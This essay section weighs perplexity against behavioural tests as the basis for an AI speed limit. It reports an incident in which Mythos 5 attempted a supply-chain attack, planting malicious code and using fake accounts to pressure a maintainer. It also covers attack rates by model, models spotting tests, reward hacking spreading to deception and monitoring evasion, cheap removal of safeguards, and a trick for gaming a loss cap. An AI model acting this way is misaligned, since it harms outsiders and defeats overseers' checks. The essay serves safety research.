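Flaws in reinforcement learning can also cause misbehaviour to spread, without anyone choosing harmful examples. The Chinese commentary *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) describes a November 2025 Anthropic study in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring, including in situations unlike any they had trained on. The cheating begins after pretraining, so the base model's loss does not reflect it.

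### Larger models and popular falsehoods

An older result seemed to show that better prediction made models less truthful. In 2021 Lin, Hilton and Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because they believe a superstition or popular myth. The best model they tested was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger models were generally less truthful. In one family, the largest model was 17% less truthful than one about 60 times smaller. On ordinary trivia questions with a similar form, the larger models did better.

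This can happen because log loss is lowest when a model's probabilities match how often people make each claim. Suppose 60% of the people who write about cracking knuckles say that it causes arthritis, and 40% say that it doesn't. A perfect predictor gives the myth a probability of 0.6, and if it always outputs the most probable answer, it will repeat the myth every time. A small model that has never learned the myth may give a vague or irrelevant answer, which counts as truthful if it contains no false claim.

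The trend no longer describes the models people use. Ouyang and colleagues found in 2022 that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 said that the base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, and that most of the improvement came after preference tuning. Post-training therefore did more for truthfulness than better prediction did, even though it usually raises a model's loss on ordinary text. (The questions have also been public since 2021, so a high score from a recent model may partly reflect contamination.)

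### Replaying the AISI incident

Behavioural tests put a model in a situation where it could misbehave and record what it does. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, created such a situation by accident. AISI had asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with real internet access switched on and some safeguards switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of these were among the 43 runs with Claude Mythos 5.

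In the worst case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to a real project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) says the attack caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident for AISI with simulated tools. They took the summary of earlier work that the model relied on during the long task, stopped just before the model submitted the malicious code, and added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

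After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task, but it kept attacking. With 16 additions it attacked in every run, and when the researchers also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models in this part of the study often attacked in situations where, if asked, they said attacking would cause harm.

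A question-and-answer test would have missed this failure of reliability under pressure, because the answers were good. A perplexity test measures the behaviour that mattered even less directly. Even if a tester scored the loss on transcripts of this kind of task, each 100,000 tokens long, cutting the rate of attacks from 60% to zero would lower the loss on attack-free transcripts by only about 0.000009 nats per token.

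The 60% comes from a broader test in which the researchers counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider across 100 simulated security challenges.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given for stopping short |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
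| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same score, but the score probably doesn't mean the same thing for both models. GPT-5.5 refrained from attacking mostly because it predicted that an attack wouldn't work, so it might attack if the task were easier or if it were more capable.

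Anthropic has published base-model losses for its Fable models but not for Mythos. If each Mythos model shares a base model with the Fable model of the same number, a model that attacked in 60% of runs had a base-model loss of 0.250, and one that attacked in 0.3% had a loss of 0.248, less than 1% lower. At OpenAI, attacks became more common from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, while the loss of the company's models was falling. Under the shared-base assumption, lower loss therefore went with fewer attacks at Anthropic and more at OpenAI.

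Behavioural tests also have serious problems. Mythos 5 said in only 2% of runs that someone might be testing its alignment, while the newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell whether those models have better dispositions or are better at recognising a test. GPT-6 Astra said in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, so it might act differently in a real task. Results also depend on the setting. Mythos 5.1 almost never attacked in the broad test but often did in the replay, which began with an attack already under way.

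Rare behaviour is also difficult to catch this way. A tester needs about 300,000 responses to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 100,000. But testers can choose situations that make the behaviour more likely, which is how 43 runs were enough to expose Mythos 5.

### Potential for harm

The best case for premise 6 is that a low loss is a sign of raw capability, and capability sets how much damage a model could do. A rough formula separates the parts:

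$$\text{expected harm}=\text{opportunities}\times P(\text{attempt})\times P(\text{success}\mid\text{attempt})\times\text{damage}$$

Perplexity carries some information about the last two terms and very little about $P(\text{attempt})$. A model that attempts an attack in 1% of cases and succeeds in 90% of those attempts causes more successful attacks than one that attempts an attack in 60% of cases and succeeds in 1% of them. So a more capable model can be more dangerous even if it is much less disposed to attack. Capability may also affect how often models attempt attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that attack rates rose across some model generations partly because practical barriers had stopped the less capable models.

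Capability matters even more when a person wants to do harm. In 2023, Qi and colleagues removed much of GPT-3.5 Turbo's resistance to harmful requests by fine-tuning it on ten examples, for less than $0.20. If someone can remove a model's safeguards that cheaply, its disposition offers little protection, and its capabilities become the main concern.

*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (OpenAI, 2026) and *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) both report that models with lower base-model perplexity tend to be better able to work without written reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor.

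This case is a reason to treat low perplexity as a warning, but it doesn't let anyone identify a specific danger in advance. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which values of OpenAI's curve. A correlation between loss and safety benchmark scores wouldn't show that perplexity measures safety either, because on many of those benchmarks most of the variation between models comes from general capability.

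### Kaplan's objections to a limit

Kaplan's aim is close to Pachocki's. He writes that people must avoid AI that improves itself without human oversight, and he welcomes OpenAI's data. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, lists his three objections to basing a limit on loss.

Loss doesn't capture the capability that reinforcement learning adds. A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3, judging by the losses and capability scores that Kaplan published.

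Another problem with a perplexity limit is that a developer can easily make the score worse without making the model weaker. As an extreme example, suppose the lowest loss allowed is 0.70 nats per token and a company's base model is at 0.66. The company adds a meaningless token to the vocabulary and has the model assign it a 4% probability at every step. Every real token then gets 96% of its former probability, which adds $-\ln 0.96$, or 0.041 nats, to the loss. The model now scores just over 0.70 and complies. When customers use it, the software deletes the meaningless token and restores the original probabilities exactly.

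An inspector with access to the model would spot that trick. It would be harder to object if a company changed its training data to make the model slightly worse at the kind of text in the test. A per-token limit would also leave the tokenizer loophole open. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit.

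Kaplan also objects that a cap on pretraining would push companies to work more on reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so a flaw in the scoring can teach a model to get the reward in a way nobody intended. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, the artificial tasks in which models train, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Järviniemi and colleagues likewise suspect that Mythos 5's behaviour comes from training that favours finishing the task, though they call their evidence indirect.

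It isn't clear how much a cap would add to this risk, since companies have strong commercial reasons to improve reinforcement learning with or without one. Researchers also know little about which parts of the process cause the trouble. Arguments about this have been mostly qualitative, so Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a given trait more common. If such methods work, additional reinforcement learning might become less dangerous than Kaplan fears.

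Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites another problem raised by Anthropic. Companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods, and progress might then jump once the limit moved. Pachocki's version would at least require a monitoring milestone before the limit moved.

### The case for one measure among several

Several people had defended a limited role for perplexity before Kaplan's post, and their arguments answer some of his points. Mowshowitz accepts that perplexity misses at least half the picture but still considers it a good candidate for one of the measures to track. He quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who calls it a natural metric to build limits around. Another METR employee, writing as Tenobrus, isn't sure perplexity is the right metric but thinks a limit based on it would be much better than one on computing power, because much of the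 recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently.

Larsen and colleagues agree that companies could game perplexity. But they compare it with a rule that lets a company proceed once it has written a viable safety case, an argument that its system is safe enough. A company can stretch such an argument more easily than a perplexity score. Ivanov, who estimated that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, points out that halving it is better than doing nothing and might even be the right amount.

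Another advantage of perplexity over behavioural tests is that a base model's loss doesn't depend on whether a chatbot made from it recognises a test. Pachocki expects models in the next window of loss to become better at recognising evaluations, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence than it is now. A dishonest developer could still distort the loss, but outside inspectors know much more about checking companies than about checking whether a model is behaving well only because it suspects a test.

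Despite the objections, the two companies' positions overlap. Pachocki proposed limits based on perplexity "and other measurements", and Kaplan would keep loss but also track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

If a limit counted capability after training, companies would gain nothing by shifting effort from pretraining to reinforcement learning. A company could still game this measure by testing its model with poor tools or too little time to reason. Measuring the effect on AI research addresses the danger that both men describe most directly. Lorica also plans to watch how much of the work of building new models is done by AI, and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

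A test of evasion would show whether a model could hide harmful actions from the people and programs watching it, but not how often it would try. To measure that, testers need realistic situations like the ones AISI built, and the models must be unable to tell those situations from real work.
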